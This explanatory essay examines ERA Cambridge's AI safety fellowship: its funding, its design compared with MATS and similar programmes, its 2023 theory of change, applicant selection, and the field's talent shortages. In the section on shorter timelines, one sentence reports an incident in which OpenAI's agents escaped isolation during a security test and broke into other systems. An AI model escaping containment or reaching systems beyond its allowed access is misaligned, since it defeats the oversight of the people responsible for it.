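# ERA Cambridge's theory of change: short fellowships as a route into AI safety work

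## What ERA is and how it differs from MATS, SERI and CHERI

ERA is an organisation in Cambridge, England, that pays people, whom it calls fellows, to spend about ten weeks on a supervised research project about the dangers of advanced AI. Some fellows do technical AI safety research, looking for ways to make AI systems behave as intended and stay under human control. Others work on AI governance, meaning the laws, company policies and international agreements that might limit the danger. ERA wants fellows to produce good research and also to stay in the field afterwards. Its theory of change is its step-by-step account of how a short fellowship brings that about, including the assumptions each step needs.

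Training programmes of this sort are a form of field-building, which means enlarging or strengthening a research field through training, funding and events rather than doing the research. Field-builders often speak of a talent pipeline, the sequence of stages by which newcomers become working researchers or policy staff. Introductory courses come early in that sequence, permanent jobs come at the end, and paid fellowships such as ERA's fill part of the gap. MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London, is a larger programme of the same kind. In its early years, ERA most resembled the summer fellowships of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and its Swiss counterpart, CHERI.

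### From a student project to several programmes

The fellowship began in 2021, before ERA existed as an organisation, as the summer programme of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), a university project on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Nandini Shiralkar, then an engineering student, founded it. Fellows could work on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or extreme climate change. More than 60% of the 2022 cohort were undergraduates.

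In December 2022 Shiralkar announced that the fellowship would leave CERI, which went back to being a student group, and become a separate non-profit project called the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA). This was partly because people confused CERI with SERI, CHERI, BERI and LERI, and ERA wanted to spend less time explaining which one it was. It also wanted the freedom to run a programme in another city. One commenter thought it was a mistake to give up the prestige of the word "Cambridge", though Shiralkar kept the word in the fellowship's title.

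The new organisation's first summer programme, in 2023, still covered every kind of existential risk. In 2024 ERA shifted its focus to AI. Its most detailed writing about its own methods comes from 2023, so it describes a programme that included climate and nuclear researchers as well as AI researchers.

ERA later grew quickly. According to its *Careers* page, it went from running one annual AI safety fellowship in 2025 to five or more programmes a year. With the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, it set up a fellowship on biological risks that advances in AI make worse. The first round, in early 2026, lasted eight weeks and paid £5,250 plus accommodation. Biosecurity had stopped being a separate subject at ERA in 2024, and this fellowship brought it back with a focus on AI. ERA also has a Frontier AI Security Residency, which *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed with a deadline of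 29 July 2026, for projects in cybersecurity, hardware and the verification of AI systems. Sixteen research managers now work across the two fellowships and the residency, up from seven in 2023, according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* for the earlier figure.

Most of the known money has come from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* records a first grant of $509,543 to CERI in March 2022. Open Philanthropy originally listed £815,760 for the 2023 fellowship, but revised the amount to £661,720 (about $822,620) in April 2025. If that sum paid only for the summer's 31 fellows, it came to roughly £21,000 each. Based on the annual rate of £31,200 that Nandini Shiralkar (2023) gave in *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum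 Sequence*, £4,800 of this was the fellow's own pay, and the rest had to cover housing, food, travel, an office and staff.

The dollar value of the early 2024 grant is unclear. *Existential Risk Alliance*, a grant listing from Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, gives £809,000, or about $1,015,101. Open Philanthropy lists the same amount in pounds but only $832,814. The smaller dollar figure implies an exchange rate of about $1.03 to the pound, which is far too low for 2024. Open Philanthropy probably revised this grant downwards as well and changed only the dollar figure. In 2025 it recommended a much larger grant of £1,876,458, about $2,344,072, for two fellowship programmes and a conference on technical AI governance. Together the four grants come to between $4.5 million and $4.7 million.

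### Fellow, mentor and research manager

A fellow carries out the project, and a mentor, who is an outside expert, advises on its subject matter. A research manager on ERA's staff helps the fellow plan the work, keep it on track and find useful contacts.

ERA fellows begin developing a topic before they have a mentor. In 2023, applicants outlined a project when they applied. Those who got in worked on the outline with a research manager before the summer began, and the two then looked for a suitable mentor. For 2027, ERA similarly asks accepted fellows about their background, goals and early research ideas before looking for a mentor with the right expertise. Fellows may suggest mentors, but according to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the research manager makes the final match, and ERA doesn't promise anyone a particular mentor.

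Fellows talk with their mentor for an hour a week, work in a shared office, and attend talks and workshops (more than 30 speakers and 15 workshops in eight weeks in 2025). They finish with a presentation at a symposium and a written output, which may be a policy brief, a technical report or a body of code. In 2023 Shiralkar had fellows submit an abstract at the end of week one, present their progress in week five and deliver the finished piece in week eight. Fellows who arrived without a workable question had little time to find one, which is why much of the manager's work comes before the programme starts.

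In September 2023 ERA published its managers' estimates of the time they gave each fellow. Managers held a one-hour meeting each week, which took half an hour to prepare, and spent up to three more hours a week on draft comments, talks about ideas and careers, chance conversations in the office and messages. They also spent two to five hours on each project before the fellowship and one or two hours on the final product. Over eight weeks, that adds up to between 15 and 43 hours per fellow, excluding event preparation. Under the current terms, a mentor who gives only the weekly hour spends about ten hours in total.

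So it matters a good deal who the managers are. In an anonymous survey at the end of summer 2023, some fellows complained that the managers were junior. ERA accepted the complaint but doubted that more senior people would have wanted the job. Most fellows also found it considerably more valuable to discuss the substance of their projects with mentors than with managers, though they praised managers for being available and giving quick feedback. ERA warned that its critics may not have filled in the survey. The complaint about junior managers may well be out of date. The AI fellowship's managers now include a former founding chief technology officer with a doctorate in cybersecurity, a former International Atomic Energy Agency staff member, and some recent fellows.

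The next round runs from 18 January to 26 March 2027. ERA plans to take 30 to 35 fellows in three tracks: technical AI safety, AI governance, and technical AI governance, which is technical work that makes rules for AI measurable and enforceable, such as auditing and verifying computing use. Each fellow gets £10,000, or £1,000 a week, plus travel, visa costs and meals during working hours, but must find their own housing. (ERA's home page still lists lodging among the covered costs, but the answers written for the 2027 round rule it out.) In 2023, ERA paid £600 a week and gave a free room to fellows who came to Cambridge. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, the strongest fellows can stay on as research scholars in funded full-time posts of six months or more.

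### How the programmes compare

MATS began as SERI MATS, an offshoot of the Stanford initiative, and ERA still used that name for it in 2023. SERI also ran a general summer fellowship on existential risks, which was much closer to ERA's than MATS was. The two fellowships shared a funder, Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records $210,000 from Open Philanthropy in March 2021 for the stipends of SERI's summer fellows. CHERI ran the same kind of summer programme in Switzerland. The table compares the latest ERA and MATS terms with the 2022 terms of SERI and CHERI, since those two ran in parallel with ERA's predecessor that year.

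| | ERA, January 2027 | MATS, summer 2026 | SERI, summer 2022 | CHERI, summer 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 12 weeks | 10 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Pay | £10,000 | $15,000 | $7,500 | CHF 6,000 |
| Housing | Not included | Included | For in-person fellows | For the in-person event |
| Place | Cambridge | Berkeley, London or remote | Mostly remote | Mostly remote, with a shared first week and last weekend |
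| Size | 30 to 35 | 446 fellows over four years | 33 | 21 |
| Subjects | AI safety and governance | AI safety, security and governance | Existential risks | Existential risks |
| Project | Fellow proposes, manager helps to scope | Fellow works it out with the mentor | No proposal needed to apply | Applicant offers one project or five questions |
| Mentor | Matched after acceptance | Leads the stream that the fellow joins | Matched by subject leads, in varying ways | Matched by staff, from fellows' preferences |

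In 2022 the Cambridge, Stanford and Swiss programmes (CERI, SERI and CHERI) shared a basic design. CERI's programme lasted ten weeks, paid £5,600 and had 24 fellows. It differed mainly in that everyone lived in one Cambridge college and worked in one office, while most participants at SERI and CHERI spent most of the summer apart.

ERA treated the other programmes as peers in 2023. It named the organisers of SERI MATS and CHERI as people to ask for advice on good practice, to guard against disappointing its fellows. Its *Hiring Retrospective* mentions that ERA forwarded some candidates to SERI MATS, CHERI and XLab, a similar programme at the University of Chicago. ERA presumably thought that a person who suited one of these programmes could suit another. It also opened some of its later events to participants from CHERI and XLab, found that the extra people did not make the sessions worse,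 and concluded that it should have shared more of them.

ERA claims to differ in two respects. The older claim is about autonomy. ERA wrote in its 2023 theory of change that training and infrastructure alone would not count as success, and that fellows had to develop their own research ideas and run into the limits of those ideas, so that they could one day build research agendas instead of joining other people's. A summer 2024 fellow quoted on ERA's website praised the freedom to explore ideas "openly and autonomously" and doubted that such an opportunity existed elsewhere.

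ERA's fellows have more say over their projects than MATS fellows, but only up to a point. At MATS, a fellow joins a stream under a particular mentor or team, and the project takes shape there. MATS describes one stream in which fellows work with their mentor "to assign and execute" a range of projects and have about as much freedom as a newly hired grantmaker on the mentor's team. Other streams may allow more or less freedom. ERA conceded in the same 2023 document that its mentors, who give most of the feedback on the research, effectively steer its direction. It also had only medium confidence in its assumption that projects suit the fellows who do them. ERA was not alone in starting from fellows' own ideas, as CHERI also asked applicants for a project or a set of questions in 2022.

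ERA's newer claim is that it joins technical and governance research. Its recruitment document, *Join the Team*, calls the organisation "uniquely positioned" where the two meet, and Reuben (2026), in *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*, says relatively little effort has gone into training people who can work across both. "Uniquely" is too strong, because MATS also advertises its programme as covering security and governance as well as alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), and it draws mentors from GovAI and RAND, policy institutes that also supply mentors to ERA. The difference is one of emphasis. ERA has a separate track for technical AI governance, about the same size as its other two, and fellows from all three share one office, which makes conversations between disciplines more likely.

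Providing research managers does not set ERA apart from MATS either. In the winter of 2022–23, MATS brought in staff to give participants one-to-one help with planning and obstacles, and it now promises every fellow a dedicated research manager.

About 75% of MATS fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months, so for most of them the programme lasts nine to fifteen months in total. ERA offers extensions only to its top fellows. MATS also gives each fellow a computing budget of $12,000. At the exchange rate of the 2025 grant, ERA's weekly stipend of £1,000 is worth about $1,250, which is what MATS pays. But MATS also provides housing, while rent in Cambridge will take up a substantial part of an ERA fellow's stipend.

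ERA's intended audience has broadened since 2023, when Shiralkar expected the fellowship to be most useful to students and people early in their careers. The 2027 round is open to researchers at any stage and to professionals from law, security, economics and other fields who want to bring their expertise to AI. MATS also invites people from a wide range of backgrounds, though the stream described above looks for relevant papers, degrees, jobs or earlier mentorship programmes. By contrast, CHERI deliberately gave some places in 2022 to people who knew little about existential risk, on the theory that a fellowship would change their plans more than those of someone already committed. The pools of ERA and MATS overlap. One of ERA's summer 2026 fellows already had a doctorate and had completed both MATS and LASR, another technical safety fellowship, which doesn't fit easily with the idea of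 a pipeline where each programme feeds the next.

Because ERA starts from the fellow's idea, it can take someone whose question fits no existing mentor's agenda, such as a lawyer with a problem that no AI lab is working on. The fellow also gets practice in choosing a problem, which a junior member of somebody else's project may not get. However, ERA has to find a suitable expert for every fellow in the weeks before the start, and the projects need not contribute to a common goal. ERA's managers wrote in 2023 that the fellowship was agnostic about research agendas and gave little thought to how a project fitted into a larger picture.

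MATS avoids much of that. A mentor who has picked the problem has their own reasons to want it solved, and a fellow can start sooner and may continue the work through the extension. However, the mentors' interests determine the range of research, and a fellow may finish with a good paper but little evidence that they can find the next question alone. The cohort is also more scattered than ERA's because the location depends on the mentor's preference.

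The mostly remote model that SERI and CHERI used in 2022 could take more people for the same money without requiring them to move, but it gave up much of the daily contact that CERI paid Cambridge rents to provide. CHERI took a different risk by accepting newcomers, who had the most room to change their plans but were also the most likely to decide that the field was not for them.

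## How a short fellowship is supposed to produce researchers

ERA published its theory of change in the summer of 2023, while that year's fellowship was under way. According to the theory, ERA recruits promising people early in their careers. Over eight weeks, it builds their skills and knowledge, lets them find out whether research on existential risk suits them, and introduces them to experts. Some of them then change their career plans and stay in the field. This should lead to more and better research, which should reduce the risk.

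ERA's four objectives for the fellowship were to improve fellows' understanding of existential risk, build their skills, let them test their fit for a career in the field, and connect them with other researchers. The research project was the centre of the programme and was meant to improve both understanding and skills, as were workshops and seminars on topics from the history and ethics of existential risk to time management and burnout. Sessions on writing, forecasting and building a theory of change were only for skills. Networking events and group projects were for making connections and testing fit, since a fellow who meets working researchers learns something about their jobs. Reading groups were for understanding and skills, and also for testing fit when outsiders joined.

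ERA wrote that the research project would show fellows what a career in the field involves, but didn't list it under fit, which looks like an oversight. The project is the closest a fellow comes to doing the job, so a badly chosen one can put a good researcher off the field.

ERA thought that fellows had to develop their own ideas, and that training alone would not be a success, because existential risk research was young and moved quickly. It thought lasting value would come from people who could "lead the discourse". Someone who has only learned to carry out an existing agenda becomes less useful once that agenda goes out of date.

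### Eight assumptions and a missing link

ERA listed eight assumptions behind the theory and rated its confidence in each.

| Assumption | Confidence | ERA's grounds in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| There is demand for the fellowship | High | Talks with funders and other organisers; more than 600 applicants |
| ERA has the money, staff and facilities | High | Past fundraising, two earlier rounds, ties with Cambridge |
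| Fellows are receptive to learning | High | At least 81% named learning as a top priority before they started |
| Projects suit the fellows | Medium | ERA matches mentors to fellows, but mentors largely steer the research |
| Hands-on experience helps people judge a career | Medium | Earlier fellows valued testing their fit; studies from neighbouring fields |
| Networking leads to collaboration | High | Earlier fellows valued networking most; studies of researchers' networks |
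| Researchers and policymakers will engage with fellows | Medium | Earlier fellows' answers; the range of speakers ERA attracted |
| Fellows stay engaged afterwards | Low | Personal contact with alumni and "rough googling" |

ERA was mostly confident about things it could arrange itself and less confident about what happened after the summer. The high rating for networking is the exception, and it looks too generous. Earlier fellows said they valued their new contacts, but we can't tell from that how many went on to work together.

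The evidence on career fit is also mixed. To its credit, ERA cited a 2004 study by Callanan and Benzing in a footnote, which found that students who had done internships were more likely to find career-oriented jobs but no more confident that the jobs suited them. ERA doubted that the result would apply to its own programme. If it does, a fellowship could help people get hired without doing much to help them judge whether the job suits them.

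ERA explained that its low rating for retention reflected a lack of evidence rather than a fundamental doubt. Most alumni were still studying, and some fellows had come to find out whether to leave. That is fair, but the value of the other assumptions depends on this one. Even if a fellow is eager to learn, has an ideal project and meets all the right people, the fellowship does little for AI safety if they go back to their old plans.

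The list also leaves out some assumptions that the theory needs. Fellows may be keen to learn and still not learn much in eight weeks. ERA claimed that it could affect careers "counterfactually", but none of the eight assumptions deals with what fellows would have done without the programme. Nor does the fact that 600 people applied show that anyone wants to employ fellows afterwards.

ERA deliberately left out one more link, the claim that more and better research reduces existential risk. It acknowledged that people could contest this claim and pointed to some critical reading, but said that the debate, and the question of what "better" research means, were beyond the scope of the post. This was a reasonable way to keep the post short, since no training programme can settle every question about its field. But without that link, ERA's argument supports only the conclusion that the fellowship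 increases the supply of researchers. A funder can't use it to compare the fellowship with other ways of reducing risk, and ERA can't use it to decide whether to give a place to a climate fellow or an AI fellow.

ERA set aside the general question of how research would reduce risk, but it asked fellows to answer it for their own projects. According to Shiralkar, each fellow had to include a theory of change in the abstract due at the end of week one.

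The link is contested in AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), a career guide that recommends this kind of work, acknowledges that some people think the field has done more harm than good, for instance by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. A programme that trains more people for the field amplifies the field's effect, whether good or bad.

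### How ERA would know that it had failed

ERA described five ways the fellowship could fail. It rated three as moderate risks: fellows might get a bad impression of existential risk research from the programme and turn away from it, form few useful connections (a particular worry for remote fellows), or produce little relevant research. It thought it less likely that fellows would fail to develop crucial skills or be less satisfied than its standard required. ERA added that pursuing higher satisfaction scores for their own sake would also be a failure.

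ERA listed remedies for each of these failures, such as follow-ups with alumni and more help with publishing. It had also promised to assess how certain it was of detecting each failure, but the table gives only a risk level. The table also sets no threshold for how many fellows would have to leave, or how few papers they would have to write, before ERA changed course, though ERA said it was tracking a more rigorous set of targets internally. Although ERA had said that training alone would not be a success, the table has no entry for a fellow who learns a great deal but never develops an idea of their own.

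ERA itself saw a deeper problem in judging whether the programme works. The programme succeeds if a fellow goes into existential risk research, but also if the fellow decides against it and does something else useful, because it helped them test their fit. ERA asked whether there was any reliable way to tell real success from "simply rationalising all positive outcomes", and left the question open.

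ERA could ask fellows at the start how likely they are to stay in the field, ask again at the end, and check a few years later whether they stayed. Their answers would help distinguish between departures that look the same in a simple count. A fellow who arrived set on a research career and left after discovering that they disliked research has learned something valuable, whereas the fellowship made little difference to one who was always going to become a management consultant.

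An impact consultant who commented on the post ranked it in the top 10% of more than twenty theories of change they had developed or evaluated. They praised its logic, cited evidence and openness about uncertainty. But they wrote that a fellowship "doesn't just automatically lead to intended outcomes," and thought the theory didn't explain which features of the fellowship cause the results. It could be the location, the length, the content, the application process or the way ERA matches mentors.

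The criticism matters in practice because ERA has since changed the programme. The 2027 round lasts ten weeks instead of eight and pays more. The two extra weeks could make a real difference if fellows gain most from working on the project, but may add little if they gain most from the people they meet. ERA can't determine which is true from the 2023 theory.

### What ten weeks can change

A short programme can plausibly change the direction of someone's career. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, collected career histories from people now in the field. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, ERA's main funder, and warns that she partly cherry-picked the histories, but they still show what people say they got from short programmes.

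Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, did a year of back-to-back AI safety internships after university. He calls the impact of his research in the first "kind of useless", and the last was a bit of a mess. But he learned that the field had real jobs and that he could do them. He found the research area that suited him later, in a job at Anthropic with a mentor he describes as fantastic. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the organisation he runs, would not exist without MATS, where he had time to develop an agenda and found his first colleagues. He had already completed a master's in machine learning and begun a doctorate. In both cases the short programme provided direction or contacts, and most of the research skill came from elsewhere.

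Bergal speculates that events and programmes, especially in-person ones, make people take a career change seriously after reading about it online in a detached way. Eight weeks is plenty of time for that. In ten weeks of full-time work, someone can also find out whether they can bear to spend all day on a problem with no known answer.

Research skill is harder to develop in a short fellowship. John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They considered "research taste" perhaps the most essential ability and the hardest to cultivate. It is a sense of which questions are promising, how large a project should be and what to do first. People presumably acquire it by choosing questions, seeing how they turn out and choosing again. ERA's 2023 timetable left room for one such attempt, and fellows rarely find out within the summer whether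 their question was worth asking.

Employers told Teichman that even three-month projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision, and ERA's fellowship is shorter than that. However, some of the same employers wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people, though they would produce less research. These views are compatible if the trial only has to show whether someone works well in a particular organisation. A short fellowship is better suited to identifying good researchers than to training them. ERA's funded extensions partly fix this, but only for its top fellows.

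### Who the field is short of

In 2023 ERA said that the field lacked people, basing this claim on conversations with funders and organisers of similar programmes. They were well informed but had a stake in the answer.

The supply of newcomers has since grown enormously. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on the subject, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The review concludes that the field has strong pipelines for young technical researchers but too few senior people to supervise them, especially research managers. It also reports a shortage of senior operations staff and grantmakers.

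Teichman's interviews help explain how a field can have too many applicants and too few staff. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Employers with no supervision to spare hire only people who need very little, so promising juniors can't get the jobs where they would become senior.

The hiring process itself may also be flawed. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, yet posts stayed open for months. A candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 applicants per round who looked qualified on paper. But another organisation gave work trials to people with impressive CVs and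 found them surprisingly weak, so some of this caution is justified.

80,000 Hours draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same crowded applicant pools. It argues that only a small fraction of applicants have what employers want, that those few receive several offers, and that the best candidate is often much better than the next. If so, one more excellent person is still very valuable. A large gap would also make displacement, where a fellow takes a post that a nearly equal candidate would otherwise have filled, less of a problem, but only for programmes whose fellows become top candidates.

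Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that founders and training programmes are the main limit on the field's growth. Kidd declared a conflict of interest as both a founder and a field-builder. Applications to be a MATS mentor were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year and applications to be a fellow even faster, while the number of working researchers grew by a factor of only 1.25. If that continued for three years, mentor applications would more than triple and the research workforce would roughly double. These figures support the case for founders better than the case for training, since new organisations create jobs, while new fellowships add to the number of people seeking them. However, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid data showing a shortage of founders.

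One commenter objected that rapid growth had already lowered the quality of MATS participants, and claimed that half of them could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd said this was incorrect and that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved. This did not persuade the commenter, because someone can become a better machine learning engineer without becoming more useful to AI safety. To resolve the disagreement, they would first have had to agree on what good safety research is, a question ERA set aside in 2023.

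Much of this evidence comes from a few organisations that train people or pay for training, and the interview studies are small. But these organisations would benefit from saying that the field needs as many junior researchers as possible. For technical work, they instead say that junior researchers are no longer what is scarce, so it is fairly safe to believe them.

ERA's fellowship relies on mentors, who are among the people the field lacks. A round of 30 to 35 fellows uses at least 300 hours of their time. ERA wrote in its call for the 2027 fellowship that there were "only a handful of mentors and organisations" working on its mission. That is an exaggeration, since 80,000 Hours counts more than a thousand people working full time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025. A fellowship takes up mentors' time straight away but adds new mentors only years later, if its alumni take up mentoring.

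ERA's programme fits the newer picture in some ways. Its managers take over planning and support that would otherwise fall to mentors. Some are former fellows, so the fellowship has produced a few of the research managers the field is short of. ERA now also recruits professionals with existing expertise, who may need less supervision. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* identifies a need for people who understand both the technology and policy, which ERA's technical AI governance track matches. However, the review relies on unpublished data here, and its findings on governance are its least certain.

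### If AI does the junior work

The employers in Teichman's study expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. AI agents already write whole features of a program, and experienced engineers get more out of them because they notice badly designed code that junior engineers often accept. At the time of the interviews, employers still preferred people who could run experiments quickly within an existing agenda, but most of the technical organisations expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years.

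*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) sorts research tasks by how precisely they can be specified and how easily the results can be checked. Running a defined experiment or implementing a published method is easy to specify and check, and Africa expected AI to do nearly all such work in alignment within six to twelve months of March 2026. Turning a vague worry such as "the model might deceive us" into a question that an experiment can answer is much harder to specify and check, as is deciding which problems deserve attention. Africa expected no substantial automation of that judgement within 18 months, and concluded that funders should stop paying people to implement ideas and instead back people with taste.

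If this is right, ERA looks far-sighted for insisting in 2023 that fellows develop their own ideas. A programme that taught people to carry out other people's experiments would be training them for work that AI is taking over. The ability to develop research ideas remains valuable, but it is also the hardest to teach in ten weeks, and junior jobs have been a place to learn it. If those jobs disappear, fellows who leave Cambridge with a promising idea and little experience will find it harder to get the years of practice that the theory assumes.

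In the comments on Bergal's essay, one reader guessed that perhaps half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will always be worse at research than AI systems, and said they would already give less priority to recruiting beginners. Others replied that the argument is weaker for explaining the risks and advising on policy, which account for much of the field's influence. That makes automation a bigger threat to ERA's technical track than to its governance track.

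### Less time and a wider mission

ERA's 2023 theory of change allowed for slow results. ERA expected to learn more about its effects as alumni started jobs and began to "mature into positions of increasing seniority". But in its call for the 2027 round, published at the end of August 2026, it wrote that the next two to three years could be critical for reducing the risks from frontier AI. It cited an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during a security test and broke into other systems. Someone who finishes the fellowship in March 2027 will have about 17 to 29 months of that period left, which is too short for a doctorate, let alone for becoming a senior researcher.

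There are two good replies. First, newcomers can become useful quickly. A commenter on Bergal's essay had often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Second, slow investments can be worth making even if they will probably come too late. *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose sprinting achieves 5 units of good if timelines are short and 2 if they are longer, while a slow investment such as field-building achieves 0 if they are short and 50 if they are longer. At even odds, sprinting has an expected value of 3.5 and investing has one of 25. Sprinting has the higher expected value only if the chance of short timelines is above roughly 91%.

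The result depends heavily on valuing the slow investment at 50 when timelines are longer. If it is worth only 10, the break-even point falls to about 62%. Automation might reduce its value that much, because researchers who start out through a fellowship today would reach maturity when AI does much of the research. So the case for ERA as a slow investment holds up fairly well under short timelines, but it is weaker if AI also makes most of its alumni's skills redundant.

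ERA's mission has broadened since 2023, when its main aim was a larger and stronger pool of researchers. It now calls itself a "talent and research organisation" that develops researchers, advances research and builds institutions, and it hopes that alumni will go into policy, industry and entrepreneurship as well as research. The newer aims answer some of the criticisms above, since new institutions can employ people and research can help before anyone's career has matured. But they can also conflict with the earlier aim. A fellow may learn most from pursuing their own idea until it fails, while an organisation that wants useful results within three years might do better to give them a problem chosen by an expert.

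ERA does not appear to have published a revised theory of change that deals with any of this. Its recent pages describe aims and activities, but not the assumptions, confidence ratings and failure conditions that made the 2023 version easy to examine. ERA's tone has also become more confident. In 2023 it had little evidence that fellows stayed in the field, but by autumn 2025 it was telling applicants for a programme manager job that its programmes had led to "high counterfactual impact" on the careers of more than 120 people. The manager's duties would include developing a way to measure whether the programme worked.

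## What the application records show about selection and credentials

If a ten-week programme is better at identifying good researchers than at training them, its choice of applicants matters a lot. ERA gave its fullest account of how it selects fellows in an August 2023 hiring retrospective by Oscar Delaney. That year, 556 people submitted 631 applications, as some applied in more than one subject. Just under half of the applications were for AI. ERA interviewed 80 people and accepted 31, or about one in eighteen of those who applied.

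Applicants submitted a CV, which counted for very little, and answered open-ended questions about their motivation, reasoning, experience and chosen subject. The research manager for that subject then interviewed the most promising applicants for about half an hour. In these structured interviews, the manager asked everyone the same questions, which makes the answers easier to compare.

ERA weighted the application and the interview roughly 5:3, giving the application more weight because it was much longer. That is a weak reason, because a long test can be less accurate than a short one. The interview could still change how applicants ranked. Suppose one applicant scores 8 on the application and 6 in the interview, while another scores 7 and 9. Their weighted averages are (5 × 8 + 3 × 6) ÷ 8 = 7.25 and (5 × 7 + 3 × 9) ÷ 8 = 7.75, so the second applicant ranks higher despite a lower application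 score.

ERA planned for about 20 fellows but took 31 because it liked so many of the applications, so about eleven people got in who would otherwise have missed out. ERA could test its scoring by checking whether these fellows have since done worse than the other twenty. The test would be rough, because scores were not comparable between subjects and ERA used its own judgement to decide how many places each subject got.

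The form also took applicants longer than ERA intended. ERA asked them to spend no more than two hours on it, but the 17 fellows who answered a later survey had spent 6.8 hours on average, and one had spent 20. If all 631 applications took that long, the total was about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, mostly by people who didn't get a place. The real total may be lower, since successful applicants may have tried harder than the rest. But applicants who kept to the limit were competing with people who exceeded it, so the scores partly reflected how much free time people had.

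### What the interviews added

ERA found some positive correlation between application scores and interview scores, but the interviews considerably changed the ranking of applicants. ERA took this as a reason to keep the interviews, since they would have wasted time if they had only confirmed the application scores.

Joseph Lemien, a commenter, pointed out a problem called range restriction. When only high scorers reach the second stage, the correlation between the two stages looks weaker than it is in the whole pool. If ERA had interviewed all 556 people, those with poor applications would probably have tended to interview badly too, and the two scores would have matched more closely. But the 80 it did interview all had good applications, so the differences between them were small and chance played a larger part in who came out ahead. Lemien thought ERA might have been able to skip the interviews.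 Delaney hadn't known about this research and agreed that it made sense.

Lemien was right about the correlation, but ERA had to choose 31 people from those 80, and the interviews did change their order. Drawing lots would also have changed it considerably, so the change alone doesn't show that the new order was better. To test that, ERA would have to compare both scores with the research that fellows went on to do, but it published the retrospective while that year's fellowship was still running. None of its figures show that people with higher scores became better researchers.

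Range restriction may also have given the interviews more influence than ERA intended. If the 80 application scores were all within a point of each other and the interview scores were spread over five points, the interview scores would have largely determined who got in, despite their lower weight.

### Selection in 2026

For the winter 2027 round, ERA again estimated that its essay questions would take about two hours. It planned to invite roughly the top 20% of applicants to a first interview, then give the most promising a shorter second interview while it contacted their references. ERA values "reasoning transparency and epistemic humility above all else", so it wants applicants to show how they reached their conclusions and admit what they don't know.

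In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes going through the previous winter's process as an applicant. For the first interview, applicants saw a prompt, had 30 seconds to think and recorded an answer of up to five minutes. The second was an hour-long conversation with a researcher from a policy institute, who asked many abstract questions. The process took yeedrag 3.5 hours, compared with 22 hours for MATS, and was yeedrag's favourite of the seven processes.

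yeedrag recalled that about 1% of applicants received an offer. A rejected applicant who commented on *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Winter 2026 Fellowship* had heard of more than 3,000 applications for 30 places, which is also about 1%. Neither figure is official, and both could come from the same rumour. If they are right, ERA now accepts a much smaller share of applicants than it did in 2023, and a smaller share than MATS, which takes about 4–7%. This doesn't necessarily mean ERA's fellows are stronger than those at MATS, because a quick application attracts more people with little chance of getting in.

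Each MATS research stream reviewed its own applicants until 2026, when MATS introduced a central first review. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), about 2,200 people applied for that summer's programme. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and graded the rest. On the main technical track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. About 600 people could then apply to particular streams, whose mentors ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers.

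Mentors still have a large say in who gets into MATS, which used both mentors' and applicants' rankings to decide on offers in its latest round. ERA chooses fellows before it has found their mentors, so its staff have to judge general promise instead of fit with a particular project.

### Do the scores predict performance?

*MATS fellow selection* is the best evidence on this question, but it names no author or publisher. It uses MATS's application data, mentor ratings and alumni survey, and recommends changes to the next round, so someone working at or for MATS probably wrote it. The programme size it gives also matches the 120 fellows and 100 mentors in MATS's *Summer 2026*. It reads like an internal working document, and its conclusions don't always match its tables.

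The document's clearest finding is that, in three rounds, applicants who did well on a coding test were more likely to get in, but among those admitted, test scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. It recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

The rest of the application was only a somewhat better predictor. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, one of the document's component analyses, application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three rounds. The analysis gives the figure as less than 25%, which is wrong for two of them. The percentages are probably too high, because each round had only 55 to 67 fellows. With about nine measures and 55 people, random numbers would explain around 17% of the variation on average.

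Range restriction matters here too, because only people who got in have mentor ratings. Another component, *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, compared applicants whom mentors ranked with applicants they didn't. If you pick one of each at random from the whole technical pool, the ranked one has the higher central score 82% of the time. Among those who passed the central review, this falls to 68%, while chance would give 50%. Part of the drop is expected, because the central score determined who could reach the mentors. The central score also had almost no correlation with results on a separate work test designed by Anthropic, but only 87 people took the test, and they were already a select group.

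Application data seem better at predicting who will publish. In *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a model gave a higher score to a fellow who later published than to one who didn't 72% to 78% of the time. But the samples were small, and the analysis tested the model on the same fellows used to build it, which overstates its accuracy. In the two latest rounds, the best predictor was a fellow's earlier publication record.

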